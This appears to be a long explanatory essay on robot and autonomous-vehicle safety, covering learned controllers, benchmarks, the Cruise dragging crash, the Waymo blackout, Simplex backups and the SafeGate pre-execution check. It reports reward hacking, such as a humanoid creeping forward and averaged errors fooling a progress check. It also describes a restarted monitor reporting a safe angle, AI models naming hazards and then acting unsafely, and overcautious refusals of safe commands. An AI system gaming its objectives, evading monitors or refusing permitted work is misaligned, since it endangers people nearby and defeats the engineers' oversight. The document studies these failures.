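During a test of its rollover protection, another truck was tipping out its load when a monitor detected that the trailer was tilting too far and stopped the job. An operator restarted the job remotely, and the truck finished tipping with the trailer still at the same angle. The restart had created a new monitor, which reported a safe angle until a short timer ran out, and the truck finished before then. The software treated a missing measurement as safe, the same mistake as driving on after the scanner has stopped sending data.

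Seegers and colleagues used a team of AI agents to investigate 12 past incidents. The agents worked separately, and only one saw the reporter's suspected cause. In 10 of the 12 cases, the team identified a file that the developers later repaired among its three best explanations. A single agent with the same model and tools did so in 8. The team cost about $8.69 per incident and the single agent $0.94, both very little compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

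Finding the file was easier than explaining the failure. Two Volvo engineers judged the team's explanations while looking at the developers' actual repair. One accepted an explanation in nine cases, the other in four. Twelve incidents from one company are too few to show how well AI diagnosis works in general, but the disagreement suggests that even experts who know the repair can differ over what counts as the cause.

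In a simulator, engineers can test a suspected cause directly. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this for self-driving software, whose components can exchange more than 100 messages a second. The method replaces a component's output with the ideal output, which can be generated because the simulator contains the true position of every object. Simply deleting a suspicious message doesn't work, because the next component needs it. If the collision no longer happens after the replacement, that component was responsible. On a set of real bugs, the method identified the right component and the right message every time.

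The method needs a simulation that reproduces the failure, which engineers often lack after a fault in the field. It can also give more than one correct answer. In Uber's 2018 crash, which Wan and colleagues use as their example, either a steady classification or better path prediction might have prevented the collision, so the test alone could not determine which component was at fault.

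## Behaviour that is learned rather than written

After a Volvo truck drove onto the edge of a ramp, its developers could find and change the rule that had switched off the search for drops. A learned controller contains no such rule. Its program multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order, and the robot's behaviour depends on the values those numbers were given in training.

### How engineers train a controller

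*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a small neural network that controls a simulated humanoid 1.91 metres tall. It started with 253 inputs, including the joint angles, the tilt of the body, the commanded speed and the height of the surrounding ground. These pass through three layers of 128 units each to produce 11 outputs, one for each leg joint and one for the waist. Each output shifts the target angle of its joint, and the network recalculates all 11 outputs 50 times a second. A network of this size has about 67,000 adjustable numbers, called weights.

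One way to set the weights is imitation. People, or a planning program, demonstrate a task many times, and training software adjusts the weights until the network's commands come close to the demonstrated ones.

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error. The robot tries out movements, usually in simulation, and a formula gives them a score called the reward. The software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring movements more likely. Bora trained 2,048 simulated robots at once on a laptop, and together they practised for about five months of simulated time.

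The reward is usually a sum of many terms. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) lists 13 for a four-legged robot. Matching the commanded speed has a weight of 5, keeping a regular gait 10, and tilting the body −5. None of the terms specifies which joint to move or when.

Vision-language-action models control robots by converting camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *AnyCamVLA* (2026), developers build them by taking a model already trained on images and text from the internet and training it further on recordings of robots. The resulting model can respond to objects and phrases that its developers never planned for.

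### Which surprises can engineers accept?

Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, compared two imaginary office robots. One is a mail cart that follows lines painted on the floor, so its engineer can predict its route from the layout. They called this predictability "unsurprise" and thought customers should expect it of conventional engineering. The other robot clears rubbish at night, using behaviour that a computer has evolved by trial and error. Tests show that it picks up 72% of the rubbish, but its engineer cannot explain its strange routes.

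Ronald and Sipper called this "unsurprising surprise", because the engineer expects not to understand the details and the surprise stays within known bounds. They thought engineers had to tolerate it in adaptive robots, but they wanted to keep "surprising surprise", which takes everyone completely aback, out of products. They therefore proposed extremely rigorous testing for any product with emergent behaviour.

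The distinction is useful because it doesn't require engineers to understand every weight. Its weakness is that the bounds come from tests and may not hold under other conditions. The 72% figure applies to that office and that kind of rubbish, and Ronald and Sipper conceded that the engineer would have to evolve the robot again for a different building. A learned controller can leave its known bounds in several ways.

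### A reward satisfied in the wrong way

Bora's humanoid was supposed to stand still when its commanded speed was zero, but it crept forward. Its reward for obeying the command was

exp(−v² ÷ 0.25)

where v is the drift in metres per second. The maximum is 1, and a robot drifting at 0.2 metres per second still gets 0.85. Any small advantage from moving can outweigh that loss. Bora suggests, for example, that stepping slightly forward may be easier to balance than standing still. Suppose that this advantage is worth 1 point for each metre per second:

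| Drift (m/s) | Reward for obeying | Balance advantage | Total | Total after a charge of 1.5 per m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.75 |

Without a penalty, creeping scores higher than standing still, so training favours it. Bora added one, and the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

The same robot had a stranger fault when its reward for rough terrain contained no penalty for twisting the waist. Its waist turned to the 45-degree limit and stayed there on every step. Yet this version scored higher than a corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%), so an engineer who looked only at these statistics would have preferred it.

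Progress checks during training can fail in the same way. Bora's training program made a leg-lifting exercise harder whenever the average joint error was below about 14 degrees. The robot kept both feet on the floor, and its main lifting joint missed the target by 59 degrees. Because the program averaged the error over ten joints and the whole movement, it recorded an error of about 4 degrees and kept raising the difficulty. These results come from one simulated robot, but the same arithmetic would apply to any robot with the same reward or check.

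A controller can also exploit mistakes in its simulator. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined neural-network simulators trained on recordings of a walking robot. The recordings had 10,000 rows of data and no falls, so the simulators had no examples of falling to learn from. Controllers trained in some of them fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes, but in all 80 episodes of physics tests.

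### Inputs unlike the training data

The failed controllers had moved into states 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the states a working controller reached. A network produces a command for any input, and the command doesn't show whether the network was trained on anything similar.

Even a small change can matter. Suppose a camera looks straight down at a table from 1 metre above it, and an arm has learned by imitation to reach for a cup wherever it appears in the image. Someone knocks the camera and tilts it by 5 degrees. A cup near the centre now appears to have moved by

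1 metre × tan 5° ≈ 9 centimetres

The gripper closes 9 centimetres from the cup, perhaps on a person's fingers. A hand-written program would make the same mistake, but it would store the camera's angle as a number, so an engineer could measure the angle again and correct it. The network has no single number to correct because the old angle is spread through its weights.

Tests confirm that vision-language-action models are sensitive to camera viewpoint. *AnyCamVLA* cites earlier evaluations in which success fell from over 90% to below 30% when the viewpoint changed. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found a smaller effect, with its six models averaging 58% success with a changed camera view and 60% with a changed robot. The most robust model, OpenPI, lost only 11 percentage points across all the changes, so robustness varies a good deal between models.

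*LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a set of tests that alters only the robot's set-up, includes a control loop that runs at the wrong rate and an arm whose commands are rotated by 2 to 25 degrees. If the arm and the objects were in the same positions as in training, the camera images would not show either change.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these tests. It ran seven models on 40 simulated tasks, first normally and then with 22 kinds of change, each at three strengths. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of normal runs but only 40% to 63% of the altered ones. Blocking part of the camera's view lowered success the most, to an average of a third of the normal rate. Delaying commands lowered it to just under half the normal rate.

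The models also kept, on average, about 59% of their normal success rate when instructions were reworded, ambiguous or misspelt. Failing on an ambiguous instruction is partly excusable, because the researchers kept the original goal and a person might also have guessed wrong. Failures caused by irrelevant extra wording are harder to excuse. Even the mildest form of it reduced two of the models to less than 2% of their normal success, while the other five kept 60% to 73%. Rewording alone can do similar damage. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), it lowered the success rate of one model by 10 percentage points and of two others by more than 56.

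These figures measure failed tasks, which can be harmless, as when a robot leaves a bowl on the table. They show that a high score under normal conditions is a poor guide to performance under other conditions, but they do not show how often the failures would be dangerous.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Training data often fit more than one rule. Suppose a warehouse robot has to recognise people, and 990 of the 1,000 people in its test photographs wear orange vests. Network A has learned to recognise body shapes and misses 20 people at random, so it scores 98%. Network B has learned to recognise orange vests and misses only the 10 people without one, so it scores 99% and the engineers choose it. At another warehouse, where half the people wear vests, A still detects 98% of people, but B detects 50%.

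Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification, because the data do not specify which rule the network should learn. A and B could have the same design and training data, and differ only in the random weights they started from. Testing on more photographs from the first warehouse would not help the engineers, because B would keep scoring higher.

Chen, Li and colleagues found a milder version of this. Two models, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, both succeeded in 95% of normal runs, but under altered conditions GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 57% and AVA-VLA in 50%. A third model, CogACT, succeeded in slightly fewer normal runs (94%) but did better than both under altered conditions (58%). Ranking models by their normal scores can therefore put them in the wrong order for a changed environment. The models differ in design and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of random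 starting weights.

### Why retraining one behaviour can change another

In hand-written software, an engineer can often change a robot's speed near shelves without changing its speed near people, but a neural network may use the same weights for both. For example, a very simple network might learn to set the robot's speed to 0.5 times the distance to whatever is ahead. If engineers retrained it to move faster near shelves and the factor rose to 0.8, the robot would also approach people faster, travelling at 1.6 metres per second instead of 1 when it was 2 metres away.

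Retraining can also stop a robot from practising a skill it has already learned. Bora's humanoid had worked up to walking at 1.7 metres per second. When the next stage of training began, the speed limit went back to 1 metre per second, because the saved file contained the network but not the difficulty level. The program didn't raise the limit again for 2,000 rounds. During that time the robot never practised walking faster than 1 metre per second, so nothing in training maintained that ability.

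A network can fail when another part of the robot changes, even if its own weights stay the same. Bora trained one leg controller with the arms held still. When an arm then stretched out sideways, the arm's weight loaded the hip, and the robot fell within about two seconds. This is a feature interaction between parts that share no actuator. The remedy was to give the leg controller information about the arms and train it while they moved.

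Adding inputs to a network doesn't have to change its existing behaviour. Bora added 21 inputs with weights of zero, so they had no effect at first, and the enlarged network reproduced the old commands almost exactly. This protects the old behaviour only until training resumes, when engineers have to retest the old skills as well as test the new one.

### Ordinary bugs in AI-driven robots

Learned controllers also depend on ordinary code to deliver their inputs and carry out their commands. In *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) examined 885 bugs from 80 projects whose robots use AI to perceive, plan or move. The projects included software from Unitree and Nvidia. They kept only bugs that they could reproduce or that someone had documented in pictures or video.

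The most common cause was incorrect assignment (174 bugs, or about 20%), which means giving a variable the wrong value or failing to set it properly at the start. Missing or misused access checks caused another 165, and misuse of programming interfaces caused 124. Only 118 bugs (13%) had causes specific to AI-driven robots, such as an AI model whose output did not fit the next component's input.

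Although most of the bugs were familiar mistakes, about three quarters were in new kinds of software specific to these robots, for functions such as learned movement, grasping and detailed simulation.

Ordinary mistakes seem to deserve more attention than AI-specific causes, although Liao and colleagues stress that AI-specific causes tend to produce dangerous symptoms. By their count, 87 of the 89 bugs that made a robot move abnormally, for example with a jittering arm, had ordinary causes. So did 35 of the 42 bugs that led to conflicts or collisions, some of them in simulation.

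The AI-specific bugs may be harder to trace. In 79 of the 118, either several causes produced one symptom (47 bugs) or one cause produced several symptoms (32). The researchers conclude that AI-specific bugs are more complex than ordinary ones, but they give no corresponding figure for ordinary bugs.

The study probably understates the problems of learned behaviour. A developer can report and repair a wrongly set variable, but a network that grasps badly under new lighting may have no faulty line to repair, and its owner may retrain it with more data instead of reporting a bug. The study also covered only open-source projects. It is good evidence that ordinary bugs remain common in AI-driven robots, but weak evidence that learned behaviour is a minor source of harm.

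### Recognising a hazard and then ignoring it

A robot can also do harm when its AI model understands the danger. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 23 simulated tasks. Ten had a hazard the robot could deal with, such as a power strip beside a plant that needed watering. Eight had no hazard, and five had an unsafe goal, such as cutting a battery with a knife.

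Five general-purpose AI models named the hazard and chose actions such as grasping, pouring or asking a person for help, while conventional software moved the arm. Each model attempted each task 100 times with the objects in different positions. The researchers recorded whether each attempt achieved the goal, whether it ended in a safe state, and whether it did both.

In one task, the robot had to cut fruit near a person's hand. GPT-4o mini identified the danger to the person in all 100 attempts but never asked for help, and it finished every attempt in an unsafe state. GPT-4o also identified the danger every time, but it asked for help in 88 attempts and finished the task safely in 80.

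In a watering task, GPT-4o mini recognised the electrical hazard every time, but in 52 of 100 attempts its first plan included a step to put the power strip down somewhere safe and no step to pick it up. All 52 attempts ended unsafely, and in 32 of them the robot watered the plant anyway.

Greater ability sometimes reduced safety. When Zhang and colleagues made the watering can easier to grasp, GPT-4o mini's success at watering rose from 64% to 100%, but its rate of watering safely fell from 36% to zero. The difficult grasp had been preventing some of the harm. GPT-4o, however, watered safely more often with the easier grasp.

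Instructions that emphasised safety led to more safe endings for all three models tested, but GPT-4o often left the job unfinished, so its rate of completing the task safely fell from 59% to 21%. An operator whose robot keeps stopping may be tempted to remove the instructions.

These models are well behind the best available in 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The tests also judged safety by the final state, so they could miss a danger that arose and passed during the task. Their method remains useful, because a test that only asked the models to name the hazard would have given GPT-4o mini full marks on the fruit task.

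### The flailing humanoids

In 2025 many people took two videos of Unitree humanoid robots as evidence that robots could get out of control. The first, which spread in May, shows what appears to be an H1 hanging from a frame and suddenly flailing its limbs near two workers. The H1 is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 47 kilograms. heise online's *Malfunction* reports that nobody was injured and that one of the workers switched the robot off.

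The cause is unknown. TechSpot reported that Unitree had not commented on the video's authenticity or on what went wrong. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* reported an unconfirmed theory that a tether on the robot's head had affected its balance, so that it reacted as if it were falling. heise online thought a coding error was likely, also without confirmation from Unitree.

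The second video, which the robot-fighting company REK released in July, shows a hanging robot thrashing until it brings down the crane that supports it. REK's Cix Liv blamed human error, saying "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". A policy here is a learned controller. Futurism warned that the video could be a publicity stunt, and Liv had asked people to make it go viral. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, noted that nobody had independently verified it. The two outlets also disagree on the robot's model, which Futurism calls a G1 and Ngo an H1.

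Liv's explanation is plausible. In Unitree's instructions for testing a trained G1 controller in simulation, the user lowers the robot until its feet touch the ground before starting the controller. A controller trained only on the ground learns to tip the body back upright by pushing with a leg. In a harness, the leg has no floor to push against, so it swings freely and the body recoils. The controller then responds to the recoil as if it were a new loss of balance.

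Suppose that on the ground each correction removes 80% of the robot's tilt. A 10-degree tilt then shrinks to 2 degrees and then to 0.4. Suppose that in the harness each kick instead swings the body 20% further in the opposite direction. The tilt then grows from 10 degrees to 12, then to 14.4, and reaches about 25 after five kicks. Ingenuity's swinging on Mars probably persisted for a similar reason.

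Even if Liv is right, the video is not evidence of a danger unique to learning, because a hand-written balance controller could thrash for the same reason. Engineers could have prevented the thrashing by checking that the feet were carrying weight or by training the controller on more situations. *Embrace Collisions* (2025) describes a humanoid controller trained to cope with unpredictable contacts and very large rotations of the body.

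In a later video from a shop in Russia, a customer pushed a humanoid robot, which staggered, moved towards him and flailed until people wrestled it to the floor. No injuries were reported. The cause of the robot's behaviour is not known. Some viewers called it revenge, but according to the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, the robot may have been trying to regain its balance.

### Can learning make robots safer?

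The best argument for learned controllers is that hand-written ones were often brittle. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how roboticists used to coordinate a humanoid's movements with separate algorithms, based on equations that simplified the physics of its body. A robot that relies on such equations can fall when its surroundings don't match them. Engineers can train a learned controller in simulation, where its falls hurt no one, on thousands of slopes and stumbles that nobody would have time to write rules for.

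Engineers also vary simulated properties, such as friction and the robot's weight, from one attempt to the next so that the controller cannot rely on exact values. According to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), this helps make controllers robust enough to work on real robots without further training. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with robust control on uneven ground, at high speed and in parkour.

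Learning to keep its balance makes a robot less likely to fall on someone, but this gain in safety is greatest in the conditions that training covered. Bora's humanoid practised with sudden pushes that changed its speed by up to 0.5 metres per second. In later tests, 3% of the walking robots fell after a push of that size, 27% after one twice as strong and 47% after one four times as strong. Training with stronger pushes would probably have lowered the last two figures, but engineers still have to think of the conditions to include.

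Learning therefore seems a good replacement for hand-written rules in tasks such as balance, where good rules are hard to write and practice in simulation is easy to run. The case is weaker for a rule such as "never exceed 1 metre per second near a person", which takes one line of code and can be checked by anyone. Engineers can use both by putting a written limit on the network's commands, although such limits can also cause harm.

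None of these studies compares the number of people injured by robots with learned controllers to the number injured by robots with hand-written ones. Falls in simulation are a reasonable measure of whether a robot can stay on its feet, but they give little idea of what it will do to a person standing next to it.

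## Safety functions that cause harm

A safety function is one whose only purpose is to prevent harm. Examples include a written limit on a learned controller's commands, emergency braking, and the minimal risk manoeuvre, which is the action a robot takes to reach a supposedly safe state after a fault or a crash, such as pulling over. Engineers add these functions to protect people from mistakes in the rest of the software. But safety functions are software too, and they can usually override everything else on the robot.

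### Why fault handling is hard to get right

Fault protection is the software that detects a fault and responds to it. NASA's 2009 study ranked it "among the most difficult to specify, design, and test".

Safety functions are difficult to get right partly because they seldom run. A self-driving car plans its path many times a second, so a mistake in the planner tends to show up quickly, but code for the aftermath of a serious crash may go unused for years. According to an investigation report that the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, its cars had driven more than five million miles before one of them injured a pedestrian. Until then, Cruise had no real example of how its software would behave after such a crash.

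Faulty states are also hard to create in tests. If a machine has ten subsystems and each can be working or broken, there is one combination in which everything works and 1,023 in which something doesn't. A fault can occur partway through any activity. Because fault protection involves every subsystem, a spacecraft team cannot test it properly until the rest of the craft and the test equipment are nearly ready. Problems therefore tend to appear late, and NASA reported that such problems had delayed recent missions and pushed the missions over budget.

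NASA blamed some of this difficulty on the habit of adding fault protection after designing the normal control software. This produces a machine with two top-level controllers. One runs a list of commands, and the other monitors for faults and can interrupt the first. Engineers then have to build an interface that gives each one control at the right time and keeps them from interfering with each other.

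Robert Rasmussen, who wrote an appendix to the study, gives the example of pressurising a spacecraft's propulsion system. The pressure has to settle between valve commands, but often only the timing of the commands reflects this. If fault protection interrupts the sequence for an unrelated reason, resuming it is risky because the timing no longer applies, and restarting it may not work because the system is already partly pressurised. The fault protection software has no information about the sequence's purpose, so it has no good basis for choosing between resuming and restarting.

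Rasmussen's remedy is a single controller with explicit goals, a model of how the machine behaves and an estimate of its current state. The controller can then plan around a broken valve as it would any other state. This is a convincing answer to the interface problem, but less convincing as protection against mistakes in the controller itself, because there is no separate system to catch them.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

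On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what happened next from the car's data, and Cruise published the results with parts blacked out:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
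| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

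The second movement was a minimal risk manoeuvre, which dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

The software had detected the collision but misjudged where it happened. To locate an impact, it looked up where the laser scanners had last tracked the object. The car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from those scanners, leaving visible only a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but for this side impact the software commanded the car to pull over in the outermost lane.

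The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software rejected the place where the car had stopped. If the software had located the impact correctly, or if the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software had stopped recognising the pedestrian as a person, but this made no difference, because after a collision it treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. The design did not require the vehicle to find out where that person was before moving. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

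Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term "minimal risk" overstates the safety it guarantees. The industry's standard definition of a minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, but the risk need not be the lowest available. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a crash until the position of everyone nearby is known, including anyone who might be underneath. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also lists waiting for remote confirmation among the precautions that could have prevented the dragging.

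Koopman suspects that Cruise designed its cars to clear the road quickly because the public had criticised earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic. Blocked traffic was a real problem, but checking under the car is worth blocking the road for a few seconds.

After the specialised collision detector failed, software that monitored the car for malfunctions ended the dragging. This software had no information about the pedestrian either. Her body resisted the car's motion, so one rear wheel no longer moved in step with the others, and the software responded by stopping the car. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to Koopman.

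Whether the car could have avoided hitting her is disputed. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's crash. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented it, since the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports are as favourable to Cruise as possible.

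### When every car asks for help at once

Waiting for a person's confirmation would have helped in the Cruise crash, but it caused trouble in the same city two years later. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped before or in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

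Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it adopted these requests out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked well in smaller power cuts. A short wait is a sensible precaution when it involves one car at one broken light.

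According to a timeline Waymo (2026) later gave the state regulator, the first lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual volume and replies slowed. Cars waiting for an answer stood still and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

Remote workers can keep up with cars' requests for help for hours and then quickly fall behind, as a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars shows. Suppose ten workers each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 a minute. If each car asks for help once an hour, about 13 requests arrive per minute and the workers keep up. If traffic lights go out and each moving car asks every 20 minutes as a result, 40 requests arrive per minute at first. After five minutes, nearly 90 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait more than four minutes.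 The queue stops growing only when half the fleet is standing still, because stopped cars make no new requests.

The same workers would cope easily if the cars needed help independently of one another. If each of the 800 cars had a 1% chance of needing help at any given moment, about 8 would need it at once, and the chance of more than 20 would be less than one in 10,000. But the cars run identical software, so they respond in the same way when a power cut puts hundreds of them in the same conditions. Similarly, Ariane 5's backup computer failed because it ran the same software as the main unit. Human drivers also hesitate at a dark signal, but for different lengths of time, and they don't have to wait for help from the same ten people.

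Waymo's figures allow only a rough estimate of the harm. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo says that some of the long stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Even if all of them had been at dark signals, the cars would have made more than three quarters of the crossings without a long stop. The regulator asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo gave no durations beyond the two-minute threshold. The company knew of two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car, but said it could not speculate about their wider experience.

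Since the power cut, Waymo has added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. But this removes some human checks from every car in the area at once, so a mistake in how the cars handle dark signals would affect them all. Neither change would necessarily help if a flood or a failed phone network prompted a different kind of request. A more general safeguard would be to ensure that a car never waits for an answer in the middle of an intersection.

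When cars run identical software, a crash involving one can also affect the others. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles after one of them dragged a pedestrian. The advantage is that a company can repair every car with one update, which has no equivalent for human drivers when one of them makes a mistake.

### Why a humanoid has no simple off switch

A car can at least stop, but a humanoid robot falls if an emergency stop cuts power to its motors, because it stays upright only while they keep correcting its balance. Cutting motor power is the usual emergency stop for factory machines, and it works well for wheeled robots with brakes that engage when the power fails.

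Take a robot 1.8 metres tall, like Unitree's H1. If it loses power while leaning 5 degrees and topples like a stiff pole, its head reaches the floor in about 1.3 seconds at a speed of

√(3 × 9.81 × 1.8) ≈ 7.3 metres per second

or 26 km/h. A real robot's joints would fold, so it would fall differently, but someone standing beside it would still have about a second to get out of the way. The person most likely to press the stop button is also likely to be close by.

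A better response is to keep the motors on while the robot crouches or sits down, and then cut the power. This requires working motors, a working balance controller and clear floor space. If the balance controller has failed, crouching may be impossible, and a thrashing robot can do more harm than a fallen one. Cutting the power immediately is clearly right for a humanoid hanging in a harness, because it can't fall. The safest response therefore depends on the fault and the robot's surroundings, and a stop function that has to identify both is more complicated and can go wrong in more ways.

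Shutting down can cause harm even in relatively simple machines. The SWORDS robot reportedly shut off its own motor on a hill. A drone that shuts down in flight falls on whatever is below it.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

In the Simplex arrangement, a complex controller drives the robot and a simple one serves as a backup. The complex controller may be a large program or a neural network that nobody can fully verify. The simple controller does one job that engineers can verify thoroughly, such as braking in a straight line. A switching rule transfers control to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the robot to safety.

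The rule has to allow for whatever the complex controller might do before the switch takes effect. Suppose the warehouse robot is moving towards a person at 2 metres per second. The rule runs ten times a second and the brakes take a tenth of a second to respond, so in the worst case 0.2 seconds pass before braking begins. If the complex controller accelerates at 1 metre per second squared during that time, the robot travels 0.42 metres and reaches 2.2 metres per second. Braking at 2 metres per second squared then takes

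2.2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1.21 metres

The robot needs 1.63 metres in total, so the rule must switch whenever the person is closer than that. At 1 metre per second, the distance falls to 0.58 metres, so the robot can still approach people slowly under the complex controller. The guarantee depends on the robot's maximum acceleration, not on how the complex controller makes decisions.

The rule also depends on the measured distance. If the scanner reports 3 metres when the person is 1 metre away, the rule leaves the complex controller in charge, and that controller is probably using the same wrong number. Giving the rule its own sensor and acting on the shorter of the two distances would help, but it would roughly double the false alarms if each sensor produced them equally often. Rasmussen would object to keeping two separate estimates, having argued in the NASA appendix that separate opinions can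 never be as good as one that takes all the evidence into account. That is true when the shared estimate is sound, but a bad one can mislead the safety function as well as the controller. In the Cruise crash, the car's collision detector used the tracking information that had lost the pedestrian.

A false alarm makes the robot brake unnecessarily, which is harmless in an empty aisle but could cause a collision if a forklift is close behind. The arrangement also needs a simple controller that can bring the robot to a safe state from whatever state the complex controller leaves it in. Such a controller may not exist for a running humanoid.

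Simplex adds software, because the robot now has two controllers and a switch, but engineers can concentrate their checking on a small part of the code. NASA described a similar practice in the car industry, in which software that detects a misbehaving algorithm switches to a simpler one that lets the car "limp home". It recommended that the simpler algorithm be about a tenth of the size. At NASA's rate of one remaining defect per 1,000 lines, a 50,000-line controller would have about 50 defects and a 5,000-line fallback about 5. NASA conceded that such measures protect against complexity without reducing it.

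### Monitoring the assumptions

The calculation above assumed that the robot could brake at 2 metres per second squared. With a heavy box raised, it can brake at only 0.5, so under the simple controller it would hit the person at up to 1.9 metres per second, even though the switching rule had worked as intended.

An assumption monitor checks whether a condition the safety argument relies on still holds. Here it could read the arm's height and, when a box is up, make the rule switch at 5.26 metres instead of 1.63. It could also compare the braking the robot commands with the braking it achieves, which would also reveal a wet floor or worn brakes. Other examples are the limit on the age of scanner data and the wheel check that ended the Cruise dragging. These monitors can catch unforeseen problems, as long as the problem affects something they measure.

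Monitors need to tolerate some bad readings. If 1% of readings are wrong at random and the monitor takes ten a second, stopping for every wrong reading would halt the robot about every ten seconds. Stopping only after three wrong readings in a row would reduce these false stops to about one every 28 hours, but the two extra readings take 0.2 seconds, during which the robot travels 0.4 metres. Uber made the same compromise with a much longer delay, a one-second wait before hard braking.

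Rasmussen found that spacecraft engineers adjusted such counts for many reasons, including to silence false alarms and to control the order in which responses ran. Eventually the counts no longer reflected how likely a fault was. Operators can also disable a monitor that raises too many false alarms, and it then provides no protection. The setting doesn't record whether they thought the fault was impossible or were just tired of the alarm.

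Each monitor adds code, and sometimes a sensor. If every monitor has its own response, the responses can conflict, so it is safer for most monitors to share one, such as slowing down. But to build a monitor, engineers have to write down an assumption that was previously unwritten. A robot with a few well-chosen monitors could therefore be less complex, by NASA's definition, than the same robot without them.

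### Checking a task before the robot starts

Some robots now take instructions in ordinary language, which a large language model (an AI system trained on text) turns into a plan or program. An unsafe instruction can then produce a plan that the robot carries out without error. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that examines each instruction before the robot acts on it.

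In SafeGate, a language model lists the hazards of the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. SafeGate matches each hazard to a human-written template that states how to prevent it. Fixed rules then determine whether it authorises the task, rejects it or requests more information. It would reject an order to throw a knife at someone, and should query an order to take an unspecified bottle from the fridge to a person in the bedroom. An authorised task gets a "contract" of conditions that must hold while the robot works. SafeGate checks the robot's plan against these conditions in advance and monitors them during the task.

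The researchers tested the decision stage on a set of 230 written commands. They compared it with two general AI models and with SELP and RoboGuard, two systems that check robot plans against safety constraints:

| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands queried |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
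| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot query |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot query |

SafeGate was the only system tested that blocked all 100 unsafe commands without also blocking many safe ones. A perfect score on 100 commands is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. SafeGate did worst on the ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask for clarification. It did so for only 28% of them, far fewer than GPT-4o on its own.

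In a second test, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a simulated home, while RoboGuard let 28 through. A system that refused every command would also have blocked all 30, which weakens this evidence. Obi and colleagues also tried SafeGate on a real robot but reported no success rates.

A language model writes the list of hazards, and the gate applies fixed rules to it, so the gate's decisions are predictable only once the list exists. If the model overlooks a hazard, the rules can't catch it. The gate can also block useful work by rejecting safe commands, as it did with 6 of the 83.

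The monitor that runs during the task halts the robot as soon as the robot breaks a condition, then blocks all further actions so that the planner cannot override the halt. This is sensible when an arm is about to pour water over a power strip. But if the arm halts while holding a pan of hot oil above someone's lap, the monitor would also block a command to move the pan away.

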